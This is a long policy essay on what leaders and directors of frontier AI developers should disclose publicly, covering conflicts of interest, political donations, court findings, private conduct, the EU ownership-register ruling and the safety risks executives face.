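For most leaders of AI developers, the largest financial interest is their stake in the developer itself. Company law does not normally treat this stake as a conflict, because it gives executives the same incentive as other shareholders. But it is the most relevant interest for anyone worried about a hasty release. If a delay for extra testing cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, its president, Greg Brockman, would lose almost $300 million on paper, more than ninety times the value of Altman's holding in the chip maker Cerebras. A disclosure rule that covered only outside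 interests would leave out stakes like Brockman's.

Fan and Nguyen propose a board-level AI Safety Committee rather than disclosure. State company law would require AI start-ups to have one, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies. It would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, who would recommend a compliance plan to the board and require regular audits. Anthropic's two-member safety committee would not qualify. Fan and Nguyen accept that the requirement would cost start-ups money they need for growth, but consider the danger serious enough to justify it.

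Experts who are also independent may be hard to find. Paul Christiano was one of Anthropic's first five trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board while advising the government. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of start-up investors, could publish a list of candidates. But investors would then help choose the people who are supposed to restrain their companies. Outsiders would need to know the committee members' financial interests and past employers to judge their independence, so Fan and Nguyen's proposal would work better with disclosure.

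Companies can reply that boards manage conflicts better in private. Directors may tell colleagues things they would leave off a public form, and the board can then deal with the problem without embarrassing anyone. Two directors left OpenAI's board over possible conflicts, though no public disclosure rule forced them to. Holden Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with his investments.

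But private management requires a board that is both informed and independent. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt that they knew too little about his investments, and Musk was for a time xAI's only director, so he had no other directors to disclose his interests to. Confidential filing with a regulator could solve the problem of uninformed directors, and at a company like xAI it would give someone other than the founder a view of his interests. But the public could judge whether the safeguards were adequate only if companies also published any interest that bears on the developer's business and what the board did about it. The Foundation's published note on Christiano's recusals shows that such a disclosure can be a few sentences long.

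### Large companies that stay private

Some of the gap between listed and private companies is fairly recent. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the JOBS Act of 2012. Before then, a company generally had to start public reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record, including employees paid in shares. The Act introduced today's looser limits. Strauss and colleagues say that Google and Facebook had to go public as they grew, while OpenAI and Anthropic could raise billions without doing so, and they want Congress to reverse the changes. If the size of Google and Facebook was a good reason for them to report publicly, it is also a good reason for an AI developer of similar importance to do so.

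Elisabeth de Fontenay, another legal scholar, describes the original system as a bargain in which companies that accepted heavy disclosure duties received the exclusive right to raise money from the general public. She argues that regulators have undermined this bargain by letting private companies raise large amounts of capital without the same duties.

OpenAI's decisions also affect people who have never invested in it. Strauss and colleagues note that partnerships with OpenAI sharply raised the share prices of Shopify, Etsy and AMD. Shareholders in those companies were exposed to the choices of OpenAI's leaders but had no OpenAI proxy statement to read.

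Since Strauss and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have listed their shares, so the argument now matters most for OpenAI. But the law let the companies choose when to list. Anthropic's founders had run the company for more than five years before the public could read about their shareholdings and pay.

Staying private is lawful, and a company that never raised money from the public can reasonably say that it owes the public no reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preserving and Promoting the Private Company Ecosystem* describes mandatory reporting as a condition of raising capital or having many investors hold the company's securities. On this view, a company with a few dozen wealthy backers has no reason to report to anyone else. Public reporting is also expensive. David Burton counts about 150 requirements in Regulation S-K alone, which runs to 136 pages of small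 type.

The cost objection is fair for a small start-up but weak for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The items on leaders are also a small part of Regulation S-K, and a legislature could apply them without the rest. Being private need not exempt a company from disclosure. Joachim Gassen and Maximilian Muhn note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that regulators outside the US require private companies to disclose financial information, and Lipton cites the EU's reporting rules for companies above a certain size as a model.

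Reversing the JOBS Act would still be an awkward way to inform the public, because a company's effect on society has little to do with how many people own its shares. It would also bring in rules designed for investors, including the ten percent exception that could hide Ms Holt's stake. Strauss and colleagues favour the investor's test of materiality because legislators, courts and the public already understand it. Lipton argues that this test makes people who want to know about a company's social effects present their questions as questions about profit, which can distort the answers. Her own test of assets, employees and revenue reflects those effects better than the number of shareholders does. It could miss a small company that trains a very powerful model, but the computing threshold in state AI laws would cover that company.

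### Public opinion

Polling does not show whether people want this information. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. 31 percent said they were worried and 17 percent pessimistic, while 27 percent were optimistic and 11 percent excited. These answers concern the technology, so they do not establish whether respondents trust the people who run the companies.

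A better survey would measure whether people trust named leaders to put safety before profit, and which facts about those leaders people would want to see. But a majority either way would not settle the matter. Bommasani and colleagues also mention a 1984 Washington Post poll in which 65 percent of Americans opposed mandatory seat-belt laws, which few people question today.

### How much disclosure the arguments justify

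The arguments for telling people at risk who makes the decisions and for revealing conflicts of interest both support disclosing who controls a developer, who can stop a release, and which of these people's financial interests bear on its business. The argument about large private companies supports similar disclosures, because listed companies already publish much of this information. Anthropic's claims that its trustees are independent justify also asking what those trustees own. Only the comparison with public officials would justify disclosing all of a household's investments, and that comparison depends on how little control outsiders have over the company.

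The argument from risk could also be used to justify much broader disclosure, because almost anything about leaders might affect their judgement. Fan and Nguyen are concerned that several of Anthropic's early trustees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and might follow its principles instead of the interests of the company and its shareholders. But Anthropic created the trust so that someone would weigh interests other than the shareholders'. Convictions are also harder to define than shareholdings, and people can change them without telling anyone. A legislature would have to show how leaders' beliefs or private conduct bear on the job before requiring leaders to disclose them.

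## Which conduct is relevant to running an AI developer?

The leaders of an AI developer judge uncertain evidence about whether a model is safe and report what they know to directors and regulators. They also spend huge sums with suppliers and manage employees who may have to bring them bad news. A fact about a leader is relevant if it would change a careful person's view of how well the leader will do this work.

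Arguments about what leaders should disclose usually concern seven kinds of fact: financial interests, court and regulatory findings, candour towards the board, political spending, workplace conduct, personal associations and private life. These differ greatly in how relevant they are to the job, how easy they are to check and how easy they are to misuse.

### Money, court findings and candour

Financial interests are directly relevant to the job, because a leader who owns part of a supplier gains when the developer buys from it. They are also fairly easy to verify because share ownership leaves records, although the value of a stake in a private company is often a guess. The most likely abuse is exaggeration. A critic who mentioned OpenAI's huge contract with the chip maker Cerebras, but not that Sam Altman's stake in Cerebras was a trivial part of his fortune, would mislead people without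 saying anything false.

Court and regulatory findings are the easiest facts to check, because an authority has usually heard both sides and published the result. Their relevance depends on the subject. A judgment for defrauding a business partner is relevant because it concerns honesty with other people's money, but a speeding fine has almost nothing to do with the job. Settlements are harder to classify, because they are more than an accusation but less than a finding. In 2018 Elon Musk settled the SEC's case over his Twitter posts about Tesla without admitting or denying the allegations, but he paid $20 million and gave up the chair of Tesla's board. Some governments use their courts to punish critics, so a rule that counted every foreign conviction would let them damage the reputation of anyone they disliked.

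Candour towards the board may matter more for safety than anything else on the list. Directors can halt a dangerous release only if executives tell them what the tests found. But candour is very hard for outsiders to verify. When OpenAI's board accused Altman of lacking candour in 2023, it gave no example, so people who distrust him and people who think the board wronged him can both cite the episode.

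A vague accusation harms the accused and gives the public nothing to check. If a board dismisses a leader for dishonesty, a rule could require the board to identify the statement it believes was false and publish the leader's reply. But directors might then say only that they had lost confidence in the leader, even when they had good evidence of a lie.

### Political spending

US election law already requires many of AI executives' political donations to be made public, so disclosure in this category can be judged from experience. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) posts political committees' donor lists online, without anyone first deciding whether a donation is relevant to the donor's job.

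In September 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Lubin, in *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums to campaign for or against candidates but cannot give them money. Brockman's largest earlier political gifts had been about $2,700. Schouten (2026), in *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*, calculated that the couple's $25 million was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between July and late December.

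The Brockmans gave another $25 million that year to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs AI-friendly candidates in both parties. Fortune (2025) described the PAC at its launch as an effort to block cumbersome AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has given it $50 million.

These gifts are clearly linked to OpenAI's business, because the politicians they support may write the rules for AI developers, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion. He wrote on X that the donations reflected support for "policies that advance American innovation", and he told Wired, as Gizmodo reported, that the most important thing was to get AI right and make it benefit everyone. He may well believe this, even if the policies he supports could also make him richer, but outsiders can weigh his stated reasons against his financial interest only if they know about the gifts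 and the stake.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes the couple's support for Leading the Future as personal. According to the post, the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and no outside political group speaks for it. The distinction is legally correct, but it did not satisfy some OpenAI employees. They criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). In July 2026 a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Because the gifts were public, people who disagreed with Brockman could organise against him using accurate information.

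Leaders of other developers have also spent heavily, and so has one developer itself. Musk gave more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation. The public knows about the gift because Anthropic announced it. Nonprofits that are not political committees have to name fewer of their donors than political committees do, even after a federal court ruled in 2018 that the FEC had been letting them name too few.

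A disclosure rule for AI leaders could fill this gap by covering large gifts to any group that campaigns on AI law, whatever its legal form. But asking leaders about their party, votes or opinions would be dangerous, because a government could use the answers to reward supporters and punish opponents. The answers would also be weak evidence of whether someone can run an AI developer safely. Existing filings already carry some of this risk, because officials can read them. In December 2025, three months after the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc., Trump signed an order that sought to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. The timing does not show that the gift influenced him, but it helps to explain why people want such gifts disclosed.

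### Workplace conduct

Employees who expect a leader to punish them for raising problems may not report a worrying test result. Retaliation, bullying and harassment can therefore affect safety as well as harm the people who suffer them. British financial regulators already treat serious cases as relevant to whether someone is fit for a senior post.

Outsiders can check a tribunal's decision, but many workplace claims end in a confidential settlement. A settlement doesn't show whether the claim was true, because the employer may have paid only because a trial would have cost more. Disclosing settlements would strengthen a dishonest employee's threat to bring a false claim, but complete secrecy would let a company pay off one victim after another.

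A confidential filing with a regulator suits this category better than publication. A regulator that learned of five settlements involving the same executive could ask for the company's internal investigations and draw its own conclusions. The public would learn of the matter only if the regulator made a finding.

### Personal associations and the Summers case

Lawrence Summers was one of the two OpenAI directors who oversaw the review of Altman's dismissal. In November 2025 a US House committee released emails between Summers and Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender who had died in 2019. On 17 November Summers said he was "deeply ashamed", took full responsibility for his "misguided decision" to keep communicating with Epstein, and announced that he was stepping back from public commitments. Two days later he resigned from OpenAI's board, which he said was in line with that announcement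 (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

OpenAI's directors said they respected Summers's decision to resign and thanked him for his contributions and perspective, according to *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (Hutchinson, 2025).

Summers acknowledged the contact, but its link to his job is much less clear. Neither he nor OpenAI connected the emails with any decision he had made as a director. The emails arguably reflected on his judgement, which a director needs. OpenAI had also chosen him partly for his standing in Washington and on Wall Street, so he was arguably less useful as a director once he had lost it. A board can reasonably consider both points, but they are hard to turn into a disclosure rule.

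A rule that made directors list their controversial acquaintances would require an official to decide who is controversial. It would cover lawyers, relatives and old classmates as well as close friends. It would also invite guilt by association, since a person who exchanged a few polite emails with someone later disgraced might appear on the same list as a close confidant.

A legislature could instead ask about specific dealings. If a director has accepted a loan, an expensive gift or a share in a business from someone who wants something from the developer, that is relevant whatever the person's reputation. This narrower rule would probably not have covered Summers's emails. His case doesn't show that it should have, since he left the board within days of the emails becoming public, without any such rule. But the emails became public only because a congressional committee had obtained documents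 from Epstein's estate, and directors' other associations will rarely get such scrutiny.

### Does conduct outside work predict conduct in it?

A leader's marriage, faith or sexuality normally has no link to the job. An exception is a chief executive's relationship with a subordinate or the head of a supplier, which is a conflict of interest that the board should know about. Checking other facts about private life usually requires intrusion. A duty to publish affairs would also give blackmailers more leverage, because they could threaten to report a breach of the rule as well as to embarrass the leader.

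The main argument for looking at leaders' private lives is that private conduct may reveal character. People who break rules at home may also break them at work, and researchers have found some evidence that they do.

*Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) examined the legal records and luxury goods of chief executives and chief financial officers. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud in their companies' financial reports. Owners of luxury goods were not, though chief executives who owned them tended to run companies with looser internal controls. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to treat a lavish lifestyle as a sign that an executive was committing fraud, as many people do. The study did not cover AI safety, and its data include only frauds that someone detected.

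*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used data that hackers stole in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. It matched the names and billing addresses of paying users to people in several professions. In the first three settings, it compared people who had a record or accusation of misconduct with similar people who had neither.

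| Group with misconduct | Number of people | Paying users in this group | Paying users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC fraud cases | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The comparison group for the SEC defendants was financial advisers of a similar age in the same counties. The difference between the two groups is the least certain of the three and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a comparison with company executives gave a clearer result.

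The fourth setting is the most similar to running an AI developer. At US public companies from 2008 to 2014, Griffin and colleagues found 47 paying users of the site among 2,654 chief executives and 48 among 2,797 chief financial officers. In an average year, 5.6 percent of companies faced a securities class action, in which investors sue together, or had misstated their accounts. The rate was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double, at companies where one of these two executives had paid for the site. The result was similar after allowing for company size, industry and the executives' legal records. Use of the site by other senior executives made no difference.

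These effects are substantial, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The company result depends on 95 people. A class action is only an allegation, and a misstatement can be an honest mistake. Some of the police officers were in the misconduct group because they had received at least five complaints, even though none had been upheld. People who pay for such a website may differ from other people who have affairs. Griffin and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out other explanations, such as badly behaved companies choosing badly behaved leaders. They also note that most people make serious mistakes at some point and that character can change.

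### What a group average says about one person

Even if the correlation is real, it is a poor basis for judging an individual. At roughly the study's rates, about 35 of every 1,000 companies in a given year would have a chief executive or chief financial officer who had paid for the website. About four of those 35 (11 percent) would face a class action or have misstated accounts, as would about 52 of the other 965 (5.4 percent).

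The risk is fairly small even when doubled, so a regulator who treated use of the website as a warning sign would suspect 35 companies and be wrong about 31 of them. The regulator would also miss 52 of the 56 companies that did have a problem.

A leader's professional record is a better guide than his or her marriage, and it can be checked without using stolen data. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as other advisers to engage in new misconduct. US brokers' disciplinary records are already public. A regulator doesn't need certainty, and a doubled risk might deserve attention when an AI developer's mistake could harm millions of people, but the case for considering leaders' marriages is weaker when better evidence is available.

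### Four filters

A legislature can narrow a disclosure rule in four ways. The first is to cover only facts related to the person's duties. An AI law could limit disclosure to facts that bear on safety decisions, the company's money, honesty towards directors and regulators, or the treatment of staff.

The second filter is to require a finding rather than an allegation. A court judgment, a regulator's decision, an admission, or an official record of a gift or shareholding would count. The third filter is a time limit, such as the ten years that US securities rules apply to leaders' legal proceedings. The reason for a limit is that people change, but it makes little sense for an interest that a leader still holds.

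The fourth filter is a money threshold, which excludes trivial interests. Securities law sets it at $120,000 for deals with insiders. A fixed sum is simple but crude, since Altman's stake in Cerebras would easily exceed that amount even though it hardly matters to him. The threshold should apply only to financial facts, because other relevant conduct, such as lying to the board about a failed safety test, may involve no payment.

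The case of Ms Holt, the fictional director who owns 4 percent of a chip supplier, shows how much the choice of filters matters. In this example, the political committee she supports campaigns on AI law, and her record includes some new details. The table applies a ten-year limit and the $120,000 threshold.

| Fact about Ms Holt | Link to duties | Finding or official record | Current or within ten years | Over $120,000 |
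|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of $800 million in a chip supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud judgment from twelve years ago, with $500,000 in damages | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two directors' complaint last year that she misled the board | Yes | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| Gifts of $2 million a year to the political committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settlement of a workplace claim three years ago for $150,000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
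| Friendship with a banker whom a court has convicted of fraud | No | None about her | Yes | Does not apply |
| Divorce last year, with a large financial settlement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With all four filters, she would have to disclose only the stake and the political gifts. If the committee campaigned on farming instead of AI, she would have to disclose only the stake, although the gifts would still be public under election law.

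Removing any one filter would change what she has to disclose. Without the time limit, she would have to disclose the fraud judgment. If allegations counted, she would have to disclose the directors' complaint and the workplace settlement, whether or not she had done anything wrong. Without the link to her duties, she would have to disclose her divorce, because it is recent, involves a lot of money and appears in a court record. Official records contain much private information, so a rule based only on whether a fact is proven would expose people's families. Removing the money threshold would add nothing to this table, but she would have to disclose even her smallest shareholdings in other suppliers.

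The strictest version leaves out the fraud judgment and the complaint that she misled the board, the two facts that might worry an AI safety researcher most. A legislature could set a longer time limit for serious dishonesty. It could also require the board to investigate such a complaint and publish any finding against her, but keep an unproven complaint confidential.

### Character attacks and selective leaks

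Critics of disclosure worry that a broad category such as "integrity" would let a leader's enemies raise almost anything. AI developers have wealthy rivals and bitter former colleagues, and some of their leaders have political opponents. Any of them could present an old quarrel or an unhappy marriage as a matter of public safety. A regulator's file of allegations would be especially dangerous, because someone could leak the damaging parts without the evidence that rebuts them. Capable people might then refuse to serve on the boards that most need them.

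Narrow criteria, published in advance, reduce these risks. An accuser would have to show that a fact belonged on the list, and a company could decline to discuss anything that did not. Every leader would answer the same questions, so disclosure alone would not make anyone look suspect. Regulation S-K already works partly this way, because it applies the broad words "ability or integrity" to a closed list of legal proceedings.

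Published criteria also make some leaks less valuable. Musk's lawyers could reveal Altman's investments at the moment that suited their case because OpenAI had never published a list. With annual disclosure, the same facts would already have been public by the time of the trial. Similarly, Brockman's donations appeared in routine election filings, but those filings don't cover promises. Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million in total. In June 2026 Brockman told staff in an internal message that the couple had no plans to give more than the first $25 million. The public learned this more than three months later, when The New York Times obtained the message.

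Narrow criteria cannot stop a newspaper, a rival or a congressional committee from publishing facts that the rule leaves out. People can also game them, as when an investor keeps a stake just below a threshold. If a political appointee could decide case by case which facts were linked to a leader's duties, a closed list would protect leaders much less. The legislature would therefore need to write the categories and thresholds into the law.

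## How much privacy and safety would leaders give up?

Leaders and board members would lose some privacy even if the rules covered only a short, closed list of facts. A few may also face more physical danger, and some may turn down the job. These harms need different remedies, though critics of disclosure often treat them as one. For example, publishing someone's investments can invade their privacy without helping anyone to attack them. An attacker could use a detail such as a street name, even though it reveals nothing embarrassing.

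### The European judgment on ownership registers

*WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022, joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20) is the best-known ruling on what company owners must reveal to the public. From 2018, EU law required member states to let anyone see who ultimately owned or controlled a company, to make it harder to launder money or finance terrorism. Anyone could use Luxembourg's online register to look up an owner's name, nationality, date and place of birth, country of residence, and the nature and size of the holding, but not the owner's home address.

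One owner who objected, known in the case as WM, ran a property company. He said he often travelled to unstable countries with high crime rates, and that publication would expose him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. The registrar refused to hide his entry. A Luxembourg court referred his case and a similar one to the EU's judges, who had to decide whether open access was lawful.

They ruled that it was not. Tax Journal's *CJEU casts doubt on beneficial ownership registers* explains that they found a "serious interference" with the rights to private life and personal data protection. A stranger could use the register to work out how rich an owner was and which businesses and countries he had invested in. Once strangers had copied the data, the owner could do little to stop them from passing it on.

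The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even a serious interference with privacy. But they found this interference "neither limited to what is strictly necessary nor proportionate", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022). The EU had previously limited access to people with a "legitimate interest", and had dropped that condition partly because the phrase was hard to define. The judges did not think this difficulty justified giving everyone access.

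Public authorities and banks checking their customers kept their access. The judges also said that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest in access, as did people likely to do business with an owner. But Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed their registers to the public, which shut out journalists too for a time.

The EU replaced open access with a new directive in 2024. Journalists, academics and civil-society groups now count as having a legitimate interest if their work concerns money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing. They don't have to justify each search, and registrars must not tell an owner which reporter looked him up. Member states had until July 2026 to introduce these access rules. A reporter investigating conflicts of interest at an AI developer would not automatically qualify, because the directive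 ties access to work on financial crime.

### Applying the test to an executive's investments

Under the European test, a measure that interferes with privacy must have a legitimate aim and help to achieve it. It must also go no further than strictly necessary, and its benefits must justify the harm. The ruling doesn't bind American legislators, but they could use the same test to decide what belongs on a list.

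An AI law could require chief executives to publish their investments so that outsiders could spot conflicts of interest. That aim is specific enough to test. A general wish for openness about powerful people would be a weaker justification, because the judges said that the EU's principle of openness concerns public institutions rather than private owners.

Disclosing leaders' stakes in the developer's suppliers, customers and rivals would help readers spot conflicts of interest. A duty to publish a complete list of investments would probably go too far, because it would also cover savings accounts, holiday homes and funds that track the whole stock market, which reveal no such conflict.

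It is less clear whether the public needs to see even the relevant financial stakes. Publication might be unnecessary if a regulator could review the same list and make executives recuse themselves. Supporters of publication would need evidence that the public catches conflicts of interest that officials miss.

A disclosure rule for frontier AI developers would have a better balance of benefit and harm than Luxembourg's register did. The register covered the owners of many small businesses that had no influence over anyone else's safety. The AI rule would probably cover a couple of hundred people at most, all of whom chose powerful jobs.

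Some of these people would also lose much less privacy than others. Dario Amodei's pay and his holding in Anthropic are already public, so a list of his relevant outside stakes would add fairly little. Anthropic's trustees have never had to publish anything about their finances, so the same list would be a big change for them.

### Attacks and threats in 2026

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Police later arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

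The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO was charged by California prosecutors with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026). He also faces federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

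Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over gunshots near the same house. In *Sam Altman's house attacked again*, Jha treats this as a second attack, but police booked the pair for negligently firing a gun, which does not imply they were aiming at Altman or his home.

*Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) describes several threats against the company. In April, a man followed an employee into its San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". That month another man, who had applied for a job under a false identity, allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children. In June, a customer demanding a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol.

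Some threats may have been jokes, but a company can't safely treat them that way. In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police, and he later said he had been joking. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that South Korean police raided the home of another user who had threatened, apparently in jest, to blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

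Liferaft, a security intelligence firm cited by Lin, found that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figure also combines threats to people and buildings, so it is better evidence of growing hostility than of the danger to any one executive.

American companies were already worried about their leaders' safety. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel where the company was holding an investor conference. The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman’s house* links the killing to wider concern about the security of executives in unpopular industries. Within days of the killing, several health insurers had removed leaders' photographs or biographies from their websites.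 Publicly traded insurers still had to name their top executives in securities filings.

Anthropic's prospectus indicates what protecting leaders costs. Lin reports that in 2025 the company spent $2.75 million on Dario Amodei's security, more than four times his salary, and $1.29 million on Daniela Amodei's. It also paid $97,055 for private flights that Dario's security programme required. The board had decided, after security studies, that the two and their families needed more protection. In 2026 the company extended security services to its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, according to Financial Express.

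Meta spent about $25.1 million on security for Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, including private aircraft, far more than Anthropic's bill of roughly $4.1 million for the Amodeis. Anthropic can easily afford that amount, but a trustee or a head of research could not pay for similar protection personally. A law that made such people more visible could require the developer to pay for their security.

### Which facts help an attacker?

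Home addresses, travel plans and family routines are the most dangerous facts to disclose because they help an attacker find the victim. According to the federal complaint quoted in Dawn's *US prosecutors say OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman*, the man accused of attacking Altman's home was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and purported addresses.

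Securities filings are unlikely to reveal home addresses. Anthropic's filings gave only a company mailbox for Dario and Daniela Amodei. News coverage can reveal more. Jha's article on the gunshots gave the neighbourhood, estimated value and some features of Altman's house.

In 2022 Congress treated federal judges' investments and home addresses differently. In May it required the courts to publish judges' financial reports, including their shareholdings, online. In December it gave judges new powers to have their home addresses and family details removed from the internet. It named the second law after Daniel Anderl, a judge's son whom a lawyer shot dead at the family's home in 2020.

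Disclosing shareholdings and board seats wouldn't tell an attacker where to find someone, but it could reveal a large fortune, which may attract kidnappers, as WM feared. The founders of the big AI developers are already widely known to be rich, so the extra risk would fall mainly on less famous people.

A list of investments can also reveal an address. Rich people often own houses and aircraft through companies, and someone who knows the name of the company may be able to find its property records or track its flights. Notes to a table of shareholdings may mention trusts for a leader's children. A disclosure rule could leave out these details without hiding a conflict of interest.

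Whether to name the person who approves a model's release is a harder question. The public has a strong claim to know, but publishing the name could make an unknown manager a target for someone who believes the model will kill people. A developer could publish only the job title and give the name to a regulator. The public would then know which position was responsible for the decision, but couldn't check whether the person in it had a conflict of interest.

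### Would good candidates stay away?

Evidence that disclosure drives away good candidates is weak, and most of it concerns public officials rather than company directors.

In 2010, California required cities to publish their employees' pay online. Alexandre Mas's *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017) compared cities that had to start publishing with cities that already did. In the cities that had to start, top managers' pay fell by about 7 percent relative to the others, and their quit rate rose by 75 percent.

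These effects are large, but the managers lost money as well as privacy, and Mas attributes the pay cuts to public dislike of high salaries. An AI executive who had to disclose a stake in a chip supplier would keep the stake. The study also covers only people who left, not those who never applied.

A federal plan might have provided better evidence of how many officials would leave over public disclosure, but Congress largely dropped it before anyone could measure this. In 2012 Congress ordered the government to put the financial reports of about 28,000 senior officials online. Opponents warned of identity theft, danger to staff abroad and trouble recruiting. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government works, recommended suspending the plan in March 2013, and Congress dropped it for most of these officials the next month.

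Recent appointments suggest that disclosure rules would not leave AI developers without directors. Vas Narasimhan, who joined Anthropic's board, and the two bankers who joined OpenAI's board already ran listed companies, so they were used to some public disclosure. Directors are also paid in return. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's new policy pays outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in share awards, plus committee fees.

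People who refuse a board seat rarely say why in public, so appointment records can't show how many candidates disclosure rules deterred. AI safety researchers may be more reluctant than bankers to accept disclosure because most of them have never led a listed company, and losing even a few could matter because so few people have their expertise. A rule might also deter people who don't want to explain a serious conflict of interest, which would be a benefit.

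### Ways to publish less

A legislature can reduce how much privacy and safety leaders give up by limiting what it publishes, when it publishes it or who can read it. Suppose Ms Holt, the fictional director, holds her $800 million stake in the chip supplier through a private company, and her brother has a stake worth $600 million. The table shows how each limit would change what readers learn.

| Design | What readers would see | What they would miss |
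|---|---|---|
| Value bands | The supplier's name and "over $50 million" for each stake | Whether her stake was worth $51 million or $800 million |
| Redaction | Both stakes and their values | The name of her private company |
| Access for people with a legitimate interest | Both stakes, if an official approved the reader's application | Everything, if the official refused |
| Regulator-only filing | Nothing | Both stakes |
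| Publication after one year | Both stakes, a year late | The conflict at the time of the board's vote |
| Exclusion of relatives | Her own stake | Her brother's stake |

Disclosing holdings in value bands rather than exact amounts loses little information if the top band is high enough. The top band for US federal officials is too low for billionaires, so a rule for AI leaders could use bands based on the share of a person's fortune, such as under 1 percent, 1 to 10 percent and over 10 percent. Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras would fall in the lowest band and his stake in the fusion company Helion in the highest, and the list wouldn't reveal his total wealth. But someone would have to check each leader's estimate of their total wealth, which is difficult when much of it is in private companies.

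The public loses little if redactions cover only addresses, family details and the names of companies that hold a house or an aircraft. But a developer could remove embarrassing facts by calling them security risks, so an outside authority should approve each redaction. Federal judges need the judiciary's approval to redact their financial reports, and the judiciary consults the US Marshals Service, which protects judges, before deciding.

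Limiting access to people with a legitimate interest would keep casual snoopers from seeing the list, but an AI law would have to define who qualifies. Journalists and academics are obvious candidates, and employees and customers also have a good claim. A resident worried about a developer's decisions might not qualify, even though the argument from public risk applies to them as much as to a journalist.

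Regulator-only filing protects privacy better than the other designs, but the public has to rely on the regulator to notice conflicts. Experience with US judges suggests that this kind of oversight can fail. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal compared judges' financial reports with court records and found that 131 federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. The judiciary already had the financial reports, and reporters found the conflicts because they could get the reports too.

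International evidence is consistent with this. *Disclosure by Politicians* (2010), by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, compared the rules on politicians' finances in 175 countries and found that public disclosure was associated with better government and less corruption, while disclosure only to parliament was not. This is a correlation, and well-governed countries may be more willing to publish.

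Confidential files can also leak. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. If a regulator collected every leader's address, debts and family details, criminals and foreign governments would badly want that file. The regulator should therefore ask only for what it needs, even if it never intends to publish any of it.

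Delayed publication works well for travel and security. If a company discloses the cost of a leader's private flights months later, an attacker can't use it to work out where that person will be tomorrow. Delay works much less well for conflicts of interest. By the time readers learned about Ms Holt's stake in the supplier, the developer might have spent billions of dollars with it, and employees or shareholders would have lost their chance to object before the vote.

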